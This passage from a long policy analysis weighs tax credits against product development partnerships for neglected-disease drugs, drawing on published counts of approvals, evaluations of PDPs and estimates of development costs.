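Small companies without profits could take cash instead. In another of the manual's examples, a loss-making company spends £3 million on an HIV vaccine and receives £240,000 from the vaccine relief and £720,000 from the general relief. Until August 2008, companies could also claim the vaccine relief on money they gave to a charity or university for qualifying research, so a company could perhaps have used it to support a PDP.

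The relief became less generous. HMRC records that the extra deduction fell from 50 to 40 percent of spending in August 2008. For small companies it fell to 20 percent in April 2011 and ended a year later, according to HMRC's *Background information and quality report*. The government ended it for small companies to stay within the limits on state aid, because it was making their general relief more generous. Corporation tax was also falling, which made every deduction worth less. By 2015 the rate was 20 percent, so the 40 percent deduction saved a large company 8 percent of its spending.

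Few companies ever used it. HMRC's *RD1 Claims for the R&D tax credit by scheme and financial year* (2015) shows ten claims a year, to the nearest ten, from 2003–04 to 2012–13, and fewer than ten in 2013–14, when companies made 18,720 claims for research relief of all kinds. The relief cost the government less than £5 million in each of those years, according to HMRC's *RD2 Cost of support claimed for the R&D tax credit by scheme* (2015). Companies claimed it on £10 million to £30 million of research spending a year, or about £210 million over the 11 years, according to the rounded figures in HMRC's *RD4 R&D expenditure used to claim R&D tax credits by scheme* (2015).

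The government announced in March 2016 that it would end the relief for spending from 1 April 2017. Its note *Vaccine research relief* (2016) reasoned that if fewer than ten companies a year were claiming the relief, it probably had little effect on what companies chose to research. The government considered direct spending programs, such as its recently announced Ross Fund, more effective and flexible.

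Despite the low take-up, the relief may have affected the companies that did claim it. One of them might have started a malaria project because of it. But the small amount claimed limits how much good the relief could have done. At an elasticity of 1, the extra research would equal the cost to the treasury, which was under £5 million a year, while DNDi alone spends many times that amount.

Supporters of tax credits can fairly say that the UK tried only a small subsidy. A subsidy of 15 percent or less was never likely to make a drug with almost no sales profitable, and 50 percent might have done better. They can also point out that the failure was inexpensive, because a tax relief that nobody claims costs almost nothing, whereas a PDP has to pay its staff whether or not its drugs work.

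### The US orphan drug tax credit

The US offered companies a much larger subsidy for a different group of diseases. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave them a tax credit for 50 percent of the cost of testing drugs for rare diseases in clinical trials, along with seven years of protection from competitors selling the same drug for the same disease. In the decade before the act, companies had brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to market.

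At first, a company could claim the credit only if it showed that the drug would be unprofitable, and few companies responded. In 1984, Congress extended the credit to drugs for any disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients. According to Yin, people blamed the slow start on the difficulty and cost of proving that a drug would lose money. A simpler explanation may be that companies don't want to develop drugs they can prove will lose money, even with half of the trial costs paid.

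Yin's 2006 draft has the best estimate of the effect on trials. It compares the change in trials for rare diseases after the law with the change for diseases that were uncommon but not rare enough to qualify. If trials for both groups had risen together, something other than the law would probably explain the increase. Yin found that the law raised the number of new trials each year for established rare diseases by 68 percent on average. This is the effect of the whole act, including its protection from competitors, but Yin argues that this protection added little because most of these drugs had patents anyway.

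The increase in trials lasted for the more common of the rare diseases, but for the rarest it was confined to the years just after the law passed. This difference matters a great deal for neglected diseases. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, attributes it to companies returning to drugs they had already discovered and abandoned, then not looking for more when those ran out. Yin concludes that tax credits seem to do less in markets with little potential revenue, because they lower the cost of research but don't change the income from sales.

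A one-time clearing of the shelves would still be worth something. Fexinidazole was sitting on a shelf, after all.

Some of the new trials were less valuable than they looked. Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials the law generated came from companies dividing a common disease into groups small enough to count as rare. Doctors then prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than expected from the size of the approved group. At least a tenth of the law's apparent effect came from relabeling trials companies would have run anyway.

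Matheny (2013), in *The economics of pharmaceutical development*, is more sceptical about the law. Matheny found no significant jump in prescriptions just below the 200,000-patient limit, where one might expect a jump if the law made more drugs available. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yin, who counted trials, because a trial may never lead to a drug that doctors prescribe. A comparison at the limit will also miss part of the effect if companies carve rare diseases out of conditions just above it, since conditions on both sides then benefit from the credit.

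Congress later reduced the credit. Before the change, the Treasury expected the credit's annual cost to rise from $2.3 billion in 2017 to $15.3 billion in 2027, according to BioCentury's *Tax reform bill cuts Orphan tax credit* (2017). The House of Representatives voted to abolish the credit, and the Senate wanted to set it at 27.5 percent. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 set it at 25 percent.

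Drug developers and policy scholars expected the cut to do little harm because stronger incentives remained, above all the freedom to charge high prices in the US (BioCentury, *Not so bad*). However, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (Yang, 2022), a thesis at Emory University, found that the cut was associated with fewer rare disease drugs in development. One thesis can't settle how large the effect was, but it gives some reason to think that the credit had encouraged drug development.

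The developers' explanation shows why a credit can work for rare diseases. Few people have each disease, but in the US patients or their insurers pay a great deal for treatment. Medical Xpress' *Research shows how much pharmaceutical companies are capitalizing on rare drug incentives* (2023) reports a finding by Sean Tu, a law professor at West Virginia University, that rare disease drugs earn companies almost as much as drugs for the general public.

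Suppose a drug for a rare disease costs $400 million to develop, the same as the invented parasite drug, and 1,000 patients a year each pay $35,000 above the cost of manufacture. Ten years of sales would bring in $350 million after manufacturing costs, so the company would lose $50 million and doesn't develop the drug. A credit for a quarter of the development cost would turn that loss into a $50 million profit. The parasite drug, with $50 million in sales, would still lose $150 million if the government paid half of its development cost.

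Drugs for many neglected diseases have in principle always qualified for the US credit. Hardly any Americans have sleeping sickness, for example, so a drug for it falls well under the 200,000-patient limit. Yet the credit existed for most of the period in which Kremer counted so few new drugs for tropical diseases. Covering half the cost of trials was evidently not enough to bring companies back in large numbers.

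The UK relief covered three diseases, malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, and drew about ten claims a year. The Global Fund buys drugs for all three on patients' behalf, so a credit should have had a better chance with them than with diseases that have no such buyer.

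## Whether the partnerships have produced medicines that firms would not have

Tax credits brought few companies back to neglected diseases. PDPs have helped develop many products, but companies might have developed some of them anyway. A first step in finding out is to compare how many new drugs appeared before and after PDPs began.

### New drugs before and after 2000

*Drug development for neglected diseases* (Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues, 2002) found that 16 of the 1,393 new chemical entities that reached the market between 1975 and 1999, or 1.1 percent, were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. This is the count that people quote most often.

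The true number is probably higher than 16. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010), in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, repeated the count using the same method and found 32. They also found that five of the original 16 drugs hadn't won approval in those years. The 32 drugs are still only 2.3 percent of the total.

*The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000-11)* (Pedrique et al., 2013) covered the next 12 years. It used a longer list of 49 neglected diseases, which included malaria, tuberculosis and various diarrheal diseases but left out HIV because it isn't confined to poor countries. Regulators approved 850 new products in that period, 37 of them for neglected diseases. DNDi initiated the study, according to Bradol, who co-wrote it, in *La recherche sur les maladies négligées toujours en panne*. The results don't flatter PDPs, so DNDi's role is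 probably not a reason to suspect bias.

The most recent comparable count is by Ferreira and Andricopulo of the University of São Paulo. They found that eight of 256 drugs approved between January 2012 and September 2018 were for neglected diseases, according to Infection Control Today's *Neglected Diseases Continue to Require Attention Despite Progress*.

| Count | Period | All diseases | Neglected diseases |
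|---|---|---|---|
| Trouiller and colleagues | 1975–1999 | 1,393 new chemical entities | 16 (1.1%) |
| Pedrique and colleagues | 2000–2011 | 850 new products of all kinds | 37 (4.4%) |
| Pedrique and colleagues | 2000–2011 | 336 new chemical entities | 4 (1.2%) |
| Ferreira and Andricopulo | 2012–September 2018 | 256 new drugs | 8 (3.1%) |

The fourfold difference between the first two rows overstates the improvement, because the 850 products include vaccines, new combinations and new uses of old drugs, which Trouiller and colleagues mostly left out. Among new chemical entities alone, the share for neglected diseases barely rose, from 1.1 to 1.2 percent. Three of the four new entities were for malaria, all based on artemisinin, a compound from the 1970s. None was for tuberculosis or for any of the diseases that WHO lists as neglected tropical diseases, such as sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis.

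The record to 2011 isn't quite as bad for PDPs as it looks. By MMV's estimate, a new malaria drug takes 13 to 15 years, so a project that began from nothing in 2000 couldn't have reached patients by 2011. New combinations take much less time, and more of those did appear. Pedrique and colleagues calculate that an average of 2.4 new drugs of all kinds for neglected diseases appeared each year from 2000 to 2011, compared with 0.6 or 1.3 a year before then, depending on which earlier count is used. They warn that the counts used different definitions.

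The drugs from 2012 to 2018 should be a better test, because by then the first PDPs had had time to develop something new. Two of them were new chemical entities, bedaquiline for tuberculosis and tafenoquine for a form of malaria, according to Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research funder's news service. Again, none was for a neglected tropical disease, although the count stopped two months before fexinidazole received a positive opinion in Europe.

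### What drew companies back

The number of approvals says little about what was going on in laboratories. Moran, Ropars and colleagues (2005), in *Executive Summary for The New Landscape of Neglected Disease Drug Development*, looked at drugs that were still in development. They worked at the London School of Economics with money from the Wellcome Trust, which had also given a little to PDPs. At the end of 2004 they found 63 active projects, far more than at any time in the previous two decades. Partnerships were running three-quarters of them. (This includes projects at TDR, the WHO-based research program.)

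Large drug companies were involved in 32 of the projects, 16 with a partnership and 16 without. Moran and colleagues interviewed the companies and concluded that none expected to make money from these drugs. The companies wanted to protect their reputations, answer ethical criticism, and establish themselves in developing countries whose markets were growing. Governments had introduced no significant new incentives. Some companies that had stayed away said that only a "ridiculously large" commercial incentive would bring them back.

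Companies no longer had to do as much of the work themselves. Before 2000, governments expected them to run the late trials in poor countries. These trials are expensive and carry a risk of lawsuits, and most companies had little idea how to run them. Companies now did the early chemistry and then looked for a public partner to help with the trials. Moran and colleagues thought this arrangement probably depended on having such partners.

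Small companies, by contrast, wanted to make a profit, either from products for the neglected disease or by learning about a compound they hoped to sell in rich countries. Many of the companies with such a compound needed a PDP to pay the full cost of the extra research and would probably have dropped that research otherwise.

These findings are the best available evidence that PDPs changed what companies did, but they come largely from interviews. A small company that depends partly on PDP contracts for income has a reason to say it couldn't do the work without them.

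Moran and colleagues also forecast that the existing projects would yield eight or nine drugs within five years, six or seven of them from partnerships, if there was enough money and the usual share of candidates failed.

It's hard to say exactly how many drugs arrived, because Cohen and colleagues counted 26 new products between 2000 and May 2009 but didn't separate the years after 2004. Ten of the 26 were HIV drugs approved for children, which Moran and colleagues probably didn't have in mind. Eleven were for malaria. DNDi's combination drugs ASMQ, for malaria, and NECT, for sleeping sickness, came out in 2008 and 2009, while Dacart failed after its Phase 3 trials. It is therefore plausible that eight or nine drugs had arrived by the end of 2009.

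The forecast looks less good when judged by the kind of drugs that resulted. Nearly half of the partnerships' projects in 2004 aimed at compounds that would attack the parasite or microbe in a new way, but hardly any of the drugs that arrived in the next few years did so. No new tuberculosis drug had appeared by May 2009. Pretomanid, which the TB Alliance already had in preclinical development when Moran and colleagues were writing, won approval in 2019.

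### What the partnerships have delivered since 2010

PATH's *Keeping the Promise*, a joint report by 12 PDPs including PATH itself, a large health nonprofit, counts 66 new health technologies since 2010 and says they have reached more than 2.4 billion people. It claims that PDPs and their partners develop products that "would otherwise likely not exist". The 66 include vaccines, diagnostic tests and other technologies as well as drugs (TB Alliance, 2021). A web page by the same coalition, *PDPs as global leaders*, gives a count of "nearly 80" technologies but the same figure of 2.4 billion people.

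Totals like these depend heavily on what they include. Policy Cures Research, a group that tracks research on diseases of the poor, lists 183 approved products for neglected diseases since 1999. Its *Infectious Disease R&D Tracker*, which also covers emerging infectious diseases, lists 1,314.

A more independent evaluation comes from the Dutch government, which gave about €100 million to six PDPs between 2015 and 2021 through its PDP III Fund and hired outside evaluators to assess the results. In *Evaluation PDP III Fund 2015-2021*, Spit, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) found that 30 products had advanced by at least one stage of development and that 12 had reached the market. They name all 12, so it's possible to sort them.

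| Type of product | Products |
|---|---|
| Drug with a new active molecule | Fexinidazole, tafenoquine, pretomanid |
| New combination or form of known drugs | Pyronaridine-artesunate tablets and children's granules, artesunate rectal capsules |
| Vaginal ring that releases an HIV drug | Dapivirine ring |
| Diagnostic test | Three for tuberculosis, two for COVID-19 |

Only a quarter of the products are drugs with a new molecule. Two are COVID-19 tests, which fit poorly on a list of products the market neglects, since companies had strong reasons to make them in 2020.

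A new molecule isn't necessarily worth more than a new form of an old one, though. DNDi told the evaluators that its malaria combination ASAQ, made from two existing drugs, had provided over 500 million treatments, while fexinidazole had treated 134 patients. MMV reported distributing 3.8 million capsules of artesunate, an existing drug, for children with severe malaria who are too far from a hospital to get an injection in time.

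Spit and colleagues judged the six PDPs effective and recommended keeping flexible, long-term funding in any future program. Their report is useful for checking which products exist, but it is weaker evidence of what difference the PDPs made. The evaluators had about five weeks to collect data and relied on the ministry and the PDPs to help find interviewees, although they made the final selection and added experts of their own. They repeat the figure of 2.4 billion people without testing it. The Dutch money covered only 3 to 10 percent of each PDP's spending, so nobody can credit all 12 products to it. The evaluators also say that in an evaluation of this kind the counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise, "cannot be established".

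The ministry had assumed that its grants would lead companies to invest more in the partnerships' work, but the evaluators saw no sign of an increase, which counts against the PDPs.

### Programs that have failed so far

A list of the partnerships' products leaves out spending that did not lead to a product. IAVI has been working on an HIV vaccine since 1996. It received €19.2 million from the Dutch fund, as much as DNDi and more than any of the other four. Five of its vaccine and antibody candidates moved forward a stage in that time, but it had no product on the market.

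IAVI was part of a much larger effort to develop an HIV vaccine. In 2007 the world spent $1.8 billion on HIV research specific to developing countries, according to Cohen and colleagues, and about $1.15 billion of that (64 percent) went to vaccines. Companies and public institutes haven't produced a vaccine either, so IAVI's record is poor evidence that a subsidized company would have done better.

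Another 18 percent of the 2007 money, over $300 million, went to microbicides, which are gels, rings and similar products that women can use to protect themselves from HIV. None had won approval by May 2009. The International Partnership for Microbicides received a positive opinion from the European Medicines Agency for its dapivirine ring in 2020, and WHO now recommends the ring as an additional choice for women at substantial risk. When Spit and colleagues wrote, African countries were still considering it, and there were no figures on how many women had used it.

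Some PDPs haven't survived as separate organizations. In 2005, Moran and colleagues found only four drug development partnerships apart from TDR, and PATH later absorbed one of them, the Institute for OneWorld Health. IAVI took over the tuberculosis vaccine work of Aeras, which the Dutch had funded in an earlier round. A merger can be sensible, and if a PDP closes because its candidates didn't work, its donors can spend the money on something else. But counting only the PDPs that still operate will make the model seem more successful than it has been.

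Pedrique and colleagues found that, at the end of 2011, 13 of the 49 diseases on their list lacked adequate treatment or prevention and had no clinical research under way. One was mycetoma, a disfiguring infection that DNDi has since started working on.

### Would companies have developed these drugs anyway?

The easiest cases to judge are drugs that a company owned and had given up on, such as fexinidazole. There is no sign that any company meant to go back to it. At the end of 2011, nonprofits were sponsoring all three of the new chemical entities in trials for neglected tropical diseases.

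It's harder to tell whether a PDP made the difference when the company was already working on the drug. The 16 projects that large companies were running alone in 2004 show that they would do some research without a PDP. But most of these companies planned to look for a partner once the drug was ready for trials in patients. Without PDPs, they might well have done the chemistry but might not have run the trials. A PDP that joins at this stage can fairly take credit for making the medicine possible, but not for all the research behind it.

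Before PDPs existed, companies working alone brought drugs for these diseases to market, but poor patients mostly couldn't use them. Moran and colleagues rated 21 drug projects completed between 1975 and 2004. Companies had carried out 13 of them alone, and only one of the resulting drugs, albendazole for worm infections, was widely available and useful in developing countries. The others were often too expensive, sometimes costing thousands of dollars per patient, because companies had designed them for travelers, soldiers or patients in rich countries. Of the eight projects with a public partner, three had a major effect on health.

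The numbers are small, and the public partner in those eight was TDR or a university rather than a modern PDP. TDR may also have picked the drugs that looked most promising. One of the three successes was the river blindness drug ivermectin, and much of the reason it reached so many people is that Merck gave it away.

Coartem, the Novartis malaria drug, is a more telling case because it appears on both sides of the comparison. Industry first registered it alone, as a four-dose course that excluded children under 10 kilograms. Five years later, with TDR's help, it was registered for young children, whom malaria is most likely to kill. Moran and colleagues rated the first version poorly and the second as one of the three major successes. The molecule was the same, so the ratings differed because of which patients the developers had in mind. However, Novartis might eventually have developed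 a version for children without TDR, and it had five more years of experience with the drug by the second registration.

PDPs might also have taken over work that companies would otherwise have done. This can be roughly checked against Cohen and colleagues' figures. From 1975 to 1999, companies paid for the clinical development of 38 new products for neglected diseases, or 1.5 a year, and partnerships paid for seven, or 0.3 a year. From 2000 to May 2009, companies and partnerships each paid for 12, or 1.3 a year. Companies' annual output therefore fell a little, while partnerships' rose by about four times that amount.

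The increase in new products, which seems to favor PDPs, depends on the HIV drugs newly approved for children. If we exclude those drugs from both periods, the total rises only from 1.6 products a year to 1.7. PDPs may have added very little in their first decade, or companies might have done even less without the partnerships.

The answer probably differs by disease. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*, a study of applications for new drug names up to 2022, found no significant activity on neglected diseases among the major drug companies, except on dengue and other viral diseases. There is some market for dengue products among travelers and in middle-income countries. *R&D for neglected tropical diseases* (2024), by the advocacy group GHTC, lists a second dengue vaccine, approved in 2022, and the first vaccine for chikungunya, another viral disease, approved in 2023.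 A donor who wants to fund research that firms would not do themselves would do better to support a PDP for sleeping sickness than one for dengue.

### How much better health the drugs explain

Even if a drug wouldn't have existed without a PDP, the number of people who took it overstates the benefit. Suppose a million people take a new malaria drug that cures 97 percent of patients instead of an older one that cures 94 percent. The new drug has reached a million people, but it has cured only 30,000 more than the older one would have. The PDPs' figure of 2.4 billion counts the people reached.

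Sleeping sickness is the PDPs' favorite example. Cases have fallen by about 98 percent since 1999, to fewer than 600 in 2024, which implies roughly 30,000 at the start. Fexinidazole can't explain much of this fall. WHO was already recording fewer than 1,000 cases a year in 2018 and 2019, about 97 percent below the 1999 level, and the 134 patients in the evaluators' table received the drug from 2020 onwards.

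Deaths follow the same pattern. Spit and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,360 deaths in 2019, 98 percent fewer than in 1990. They attribute the decline to efforts to stop transmission and find patients earlier. In practice, mobile teams test whole villages and workers control the tsetse flies that carry the parasite.

NECT is more likely to have contributed to the decline in cases, since it arrived in 2009. Melarsoprol killed one patient in 20, so replacing it could have prevented up to 500 deaths for every 10,000 people treated. A safer drug may also have made people more willing to be tested, and the mobile teams needed something to treat patients with. But the decline had begun a decade before NECT appeared, and we can't tell from the case numbers alone how much NECT contributed.

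The new pills may matter more from now on, because the remaining patients are hard to reach and a health worker can give acoziborole on the spot. If they do, PDPs will deserve some of the credit for eliminating the disease, though not for most of its decline so far.

### What would settle the question

The obvious study would compare similar diseases with and without a PDP. The figures that Cohen and colleagues collected permit a crude version.

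| Disease | Drug PDP | New products, 1975–1999 | New products, 2000–May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | MMV, from 1999 | 7 | 11 |
| Tuberculosis | TB Alliance, from 2000 | 12 | 0 |
| Sleeping sickness, leishmaniasis and Chagas disease | DNDi, from 2003 | 2 | 1 |
| Worm infections | None of their own | 9 | 0 |

Malaria did much better in approvals after it got a product development partnership (PDP), and worm infections, which had none, did worse. But tuberculosis had a PDP and did worst of all. Nine years is also too short to develop a new molecule, so someone should repeat the comparison with approvals up to the present.

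Even a longer comparison would be unreliable, because founders didn't choose diseases at random. They may have picked diseases for which research was already close to producing drugs, in which case the drugs would have appeared anyway, or diseases on which everybody else had failed, which would make PDPs look worse than they are. Large donors such as the Gates Foundation also began spending on the same diseases at about the same time, so it would be hard to separate the effect of a PDP from the effect of more money.

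It might be better to compare individual projects. MMV, for example, turned away most of its first-round applicants. If companies developed many of the rejected ideas with their own money, MMV's support probably wasn't essential to the ones it chose. If nearly all of the rejected ideas were abandoned, especially those that had come close to being chosen, that would suggest the support was needed. When a PDP drops a promising drug for lack of money, researchers could also check whether the company that owns the compound continues developing it alone. PDPs already have most of the records needed for these comparisons, including the names of the applicants they turned down.

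## Whether nonprofit development costs less

Even if PDPs develop drugs that companies would not have developed, a donor will want to know whether a subsidized company could have done the same work for less. Published cost estimates vary too widely to answer this quickly. *Non-commercial pharmaceutical R&D* (Vieira, Kimmitt and Moon, 2021) found estimates of the average cost of a new drug ranging from $43.4 million to $4.2 billion. The range is this wide partly because researchers count different things.

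### Three ways to count the cost of a drug

The simplest measure of development cost is the cash a developer spends on one drug that succeeds. A second measure adds the cash it spends on candidates that fail. A third also adds the cost of capital, which is the return the money could have earned elsewhere during development.

The Portfolio-to-Impact model can show how far apart these counts are. TDR, the WHO-based research program, built it to estimate how many products a research fund of a given size would yield. For each of 11 types of product, the model has an average cost, length and success rate for every phase from preclinical work to Phase 3. In *Funding global health product R&D*, Terry, Yamey and colleagues (2018) estimated trial costs from items such as payments per patient, supplies and staff, using an industry sourcebook. They took the lengths and success rates mainly from records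 of over 25,000 candidates, and checked all the figures in interviews with companies, funders and PDPs.

One of the 11 types is a "simple" new chemical entity, whose mechanism has already been shown to work in other drugs. The first three columns of figures below come from the model, and the others are calculated from them.

| Phase | Cost per candidate | Length | Success rate | Candidates needed for one drug | Cost including failures | With a 10.5% annual return |
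|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | $5.0m | 2.5 years | 65% | 9.6 | $48m | $125m |
| Phase 1 | $2.2m | 1.8 years | 60% | 6.2 | $14m | $29m |
| Phase 2 | $5.8m | 3.4 years | 39% | 3.7 | $22m | $35m |
| Phase 3 | $32.8m | 3.2 years | 69% | 1.4 | $47m | $56m |
| Total | $46m | 10.9 years | 10% | | $131m | $245m |

A developer has to start with nearly ten candidates to get one drug through all four phases. The last column adds a return of 10.5 percent a year from the middle of each phase to the end of Phase 3. The cost of the same drug can therefore be correctly given as $46 million without failures, $131 million with them, or $245 million with both failures and the return. Preclinical work costs only $5 million per candidate, but it makes up half of the final total because most candidates fail later and the money is tied up for almost ten years.

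A company has to count the cost of capital, since its investors could put their money into something else. A PDP's donors don't expect to be repaid, so the PDP can leave this cost out of its budget. But the donors could have spent the money on mosquito nets ten years earlier, so waiting for a drug has a cost for them too. If the cost of capital were 3 percent a year, which is closer to what a government might pay to borrow, the drug in the table would cost $156 million. Donor money therefore probably costs less than investors' money.

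The success rate can matter even more. The model defines a "complex" new chemical entity as one that works in a new way against a disease that scientists don't understand well. Taking one such candidate through all four phases costs $60 million, about a third more than for the simple kind. But only one in 40 succeeds, so the cost including failures is about $730 million. A figure for what a nonprofit's drug cost is therefore incomplete without the number of other candidates that failed.

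### DNDi's estimates and the industry's

DNDi spent between €4 million and €60 million of its own money on each of eight projects, up to and including registration. *Do costs, timeframes and attrition rates differ between non-commercial and commercial biomedical R&D?* (Moon, Vieira and Kimmitt, 2020) lists the costs by drug. NECT, which combined two existing drugs, cost €3.6 million, and fexinidazole cost €55.4 million. Acoziborole was still in trials, and DNDi expected it to cost €57.8 million.

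DNDi estimates that, allowing for failures, developing a new chemical entity costs it €60–190 million, and developing a new combination or new use of known drugs costs it €4–32 million. Both ranges exclude in-kind contributions from companies, studies carried out after registration, and the cost of getting the drug to patients. For example, the €55.4 million figure for fexinidazole excludes whatever Sanofi spent of its own money on working out how to produce the drug.

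DNDi also based its allowance for failures on average success rates for drugs against infections, taken from a 2003 study, rather than on its own record. Those rates imply that about one in eight preclinical candidates reaches the end of Phase 3. If DNDi's candidates fail more often, its drugs cost more than it estimates.

Partnerships could also fail less often. At the success rates the Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) has published for its own candidates, 18 percent would get through all four phases. The drug in the table would then cost $94 million including failures, instead of $131 million. The higher success rate might reflect the disease more than MMV's management, though, because a blood test can show within days whether a malaria drug is working.

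Estimates for drugs still in trials deserve particular caution. In 2014, DNDi expected the later trials of fexinidazole to cost €14.2 million. By 2019 it put the later trials and registration at €43.8 million.

*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016), by the economists DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, gives the best-known industry estimate, $2.6 billion per drug. It is based on a survey of ten multinational companies about 106 new drugs. DNDi's €60–190 million is about $67–213 million at the exchange rate Moon and her co-authors use, so DNDi seems to develop new molecules for less than a tenth of what companies pay.

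The two figures can't be compared directly. Young, Bekele and colleagues point out in *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* (2020) that $1.2 billion of the $2.6 billion is the cost of capital, which DNDi doesn't count. The remaining $1.4 billion is still more than six times DNDi's upper figure. Some of that gap may be the companies' in-kind work, which appears in their accounts but not in DNDi's. Unlike DNDi's drugs, most of the companies' drugs were presumably for patients in rich countries, where trials cost more and a new drug often has to beat a good existing one. The companies also supplied their costs in confidence, so outsiders can't check them.

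Industry estimates also disagree with one another, even about the cash cost of taking a single candidate through Phases 1 to 3. DiMasi and colleagues' figures add up to $339 million. Vieira and colleagues set them beside two other studies of mostly industry trials, by Sertkaya and colleagues (2014) and Jayasundara and colleagues (2019), whose figures for ordinary drugs add up to $39 million and $36 million. DNDi's two new molecules averaged $37 million, including registration. DNDi therefore looks nine times cheaper than industry or about the same, depending on which study one picks. (One possible reason for the gap is that a candidate often goes through several trials in one phase, and an estimate built up from single trials may miss some of them.)

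### Comparing nonprofits with an average

Vieira and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by collecting costs from many nonprofit developers and comparing them with the Portfolio-to-Impact model's averages. They contacted 48 organizations, including all 16 PDPs in a database of neglected disease research. Twenty-three didn't reply and 12 declined. Eight provided data on 83 products (37 drugs, 19 vaccines and 27 diagnostic tests). The researchers also interviewed 20 people, most of whom worked for the organizations.

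The researchers compared only new chemical entities. Only one organization gave data on diagnostics and two on vaccines, so reporting those figures would have revealed whose they were.

| Cost of taking one candidate through development | Nonprofits, as reported | Nonprofits, without approval costs | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple new chemical entity | $51.87m | $48.8m | $45.84m |
| Complex new chemical entity | $53.98m | $47.6m | $58.93m |

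By the reported figures, the nonprofits spent 13 percent more than the average on simple molecules and 8 percent less on complex ones. But their totals seem to include the cost of getting approval, because the phase costs don't add up to the totals without it. The model stops at the end of Phase 3, before approval. Without approval costs, the nonprofits spent about 7 percent more than the average on simple molecules and about a fifth less on complex ones.

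Neither difference means much, since each phase had only two to eight data points. The average for Phase 3 trials of simple molecules comes from two drugs, so one unusually expensive trial would have changed it. Vieira and colleagues present their result, that nonprofits and companies spend about the same on each candidate in each phase, as a hypothesis.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The model's averages aren't purely commercial, although Vieira and colleagues assume that most of the data behind them came from companies. Terry and colleagues describe the model's costs as those of a highly efficient system with staff and facilities already in place. If real companies spend more than that, nonprofits that match the model spend less than real companies do.

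In-kind contributions, by contrast, may make the nonprofits look cheaper than they were. The model counts these contributions as a cost. Vieira and colleagues asked the nonprofits to include them, but only two organizations returned their data in the requested format, and the data included DNDi's published costs, which leave out in-kind contributions.

The people involved also had an interest in the result. The nonprofits supplied their own figures and, as Vieira and colleagues acknowledge, may have had reasons to report low ones. TDR, which built the model and helped found DNDi, paid for part of the study. Suerie Moon, one of the three authors, declared that she was secretary of DNDi's board at the time. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, but the data are anonymous, so readers can't check them against named drugs.

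The study has completed peer review. Its journal publishes articles before reviewing them, so early copies are labelled "awaiting peer review". One reviewer approved the first version, and two others approved it with reservations, then approved the revised version of August 2021. The first version had tentatively suggested that nonprofits' candidates fail about as often as companies' do. A reviewer saw no basis for this in the findings, and the revision left it out.

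Leaving failure rates out of the comparison was right, but the loss is serious. A nonprofit that spends the same on each candidate as a company but succeeds half as often will pay about twice as much for each drug. Few of the organizations could supply failure rates, and their portfolios were so small that one or two failures would have changed the rate a great deal. Several interviewees also argued that failing early is good, and that an organization with few early failures may not be taking enough risks.

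### What $16.3 billion would buy

The Portfolio-to-Impact model can also estimate the cost of a whole pipeline. Young and colleagues applied an updated version to 538 candidate products for neglected diseases in development in August 2017. They estimated that developing every candidate until it launched or failed would cost $16.3 billion and lead to about 128 launches, or about $127 million per launch. The uncertainty ranges were $13.4–19.8 billion for the cost and 89–160 for the number of launches.

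Many of the launches behind the $127 million figure are products much cheaper to develop than a new drug, so the figure is not the cost of developing one. In Terry and colleagues' figures, adding a new diagnostic test to an existing technology costs $8.5 million, while taking a simple vaccine through all its phases costs $133 million before any allowance for failures. Young and colleagues expected few launches of complex new chemical entities.

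The estimate also leaves out money that developers had already spent. A drug in Phase 3 in 2017 adds only the cost of Phase 3 to the total. The model counts a product as "launched" once it has passed its last trial, so the estimate excludes the cost of registering it and preparing to manufacture it.

Bandara, Chapman and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise two years later in *Analysis of the health product pipeline for poverty-related and neglected diseases*. They expected 207 launches for $21.0 billion, or about $101 million each. The lower figure more plausibly reflects a different mix of products in the pipeline, or more products close to launch, than cheaper development, since costs are unlikely to have fallen by a fifth in two years.

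The products people want most cost far more than the average. Young and colleagues listed 18 important products that the pipeline was unlikely to deliver and estimated that developing one of each would cost another $13.6 billion to $21.8 billion, or about $760 million to $1.2 billion each. The list included highly effective vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, for which they assumed that only 5 percent of the candidates entering Phase 2 would pass it.

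A donor can use these totals to plan a budget, but not to judge whether a PDP or a company would spend the money better, because the model assigns the same cost to a given type of product whoever develops it.

### Reasons for nonprofits to cost more or less

Vieira and colleagues' interviews produced five reasons for nonprofits to have lower costs than companies and three for them to have higher costs. Nobody could say how large any of the effects were, so comparing the number of reasons isn't very useful. A more useful test is whether a subsidized company would face the same costs if it developed the same drug.

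Some of the savings come from the disease and where it occurs, rather than from the developer being a nonprofit. Trials are cheaper in poor countries, and when the existing treatment is bad enough, a small trial can show that a new one is better. The main study of acoziborole needed only about 200 patients, and a company with a tax credit could have run it in the same hospitals.

Developing products for neglected diseases has some extra costs that a company would also have to pay. Remote hospitals may need equipment and trained staff before a trial can begin, and scientists often know less about a neglected disease than about a common one. A company could avoid these costs by choosing an easier disease, which a tax credit would usually allow.

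Other savings do depend on whether a nonprofit or a company runs the project. The people interviewed said that nonprofits have lower organizational costs and that suppliers charge them less. A PDP also has no investors to repay. In the table above, this saves $89 million per drug, assuming donors' money costs 3 percent a year and investors' money costs 10.5 percent. That is probably more than a nonprofit could save on salaries and offices. A tax credit doesn't remove the cost of investors' money, because the company still has to raise the rest of its funding from investors or from its own profits.

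In-kind contributions also make a PDP cheaper for its donors, but they don't make the drug cheaper to develop. If a company contributes €20 million worth of chemistry work to a project on which the PDP spends €50 million, the drug has cost €70 million. The donors still benefit, provided the company wouldn't otherwise have used its chemists on something equally valuable for the same patients.

Supporters of PDPs sometimes add that nonprofits don't pay for marketing. This is true, but marketing isn't part of developing a drug, so this saving explains a difference in development costs only when an industry estimate counts some marketing as research, which Vieira and colleagues note can happen.

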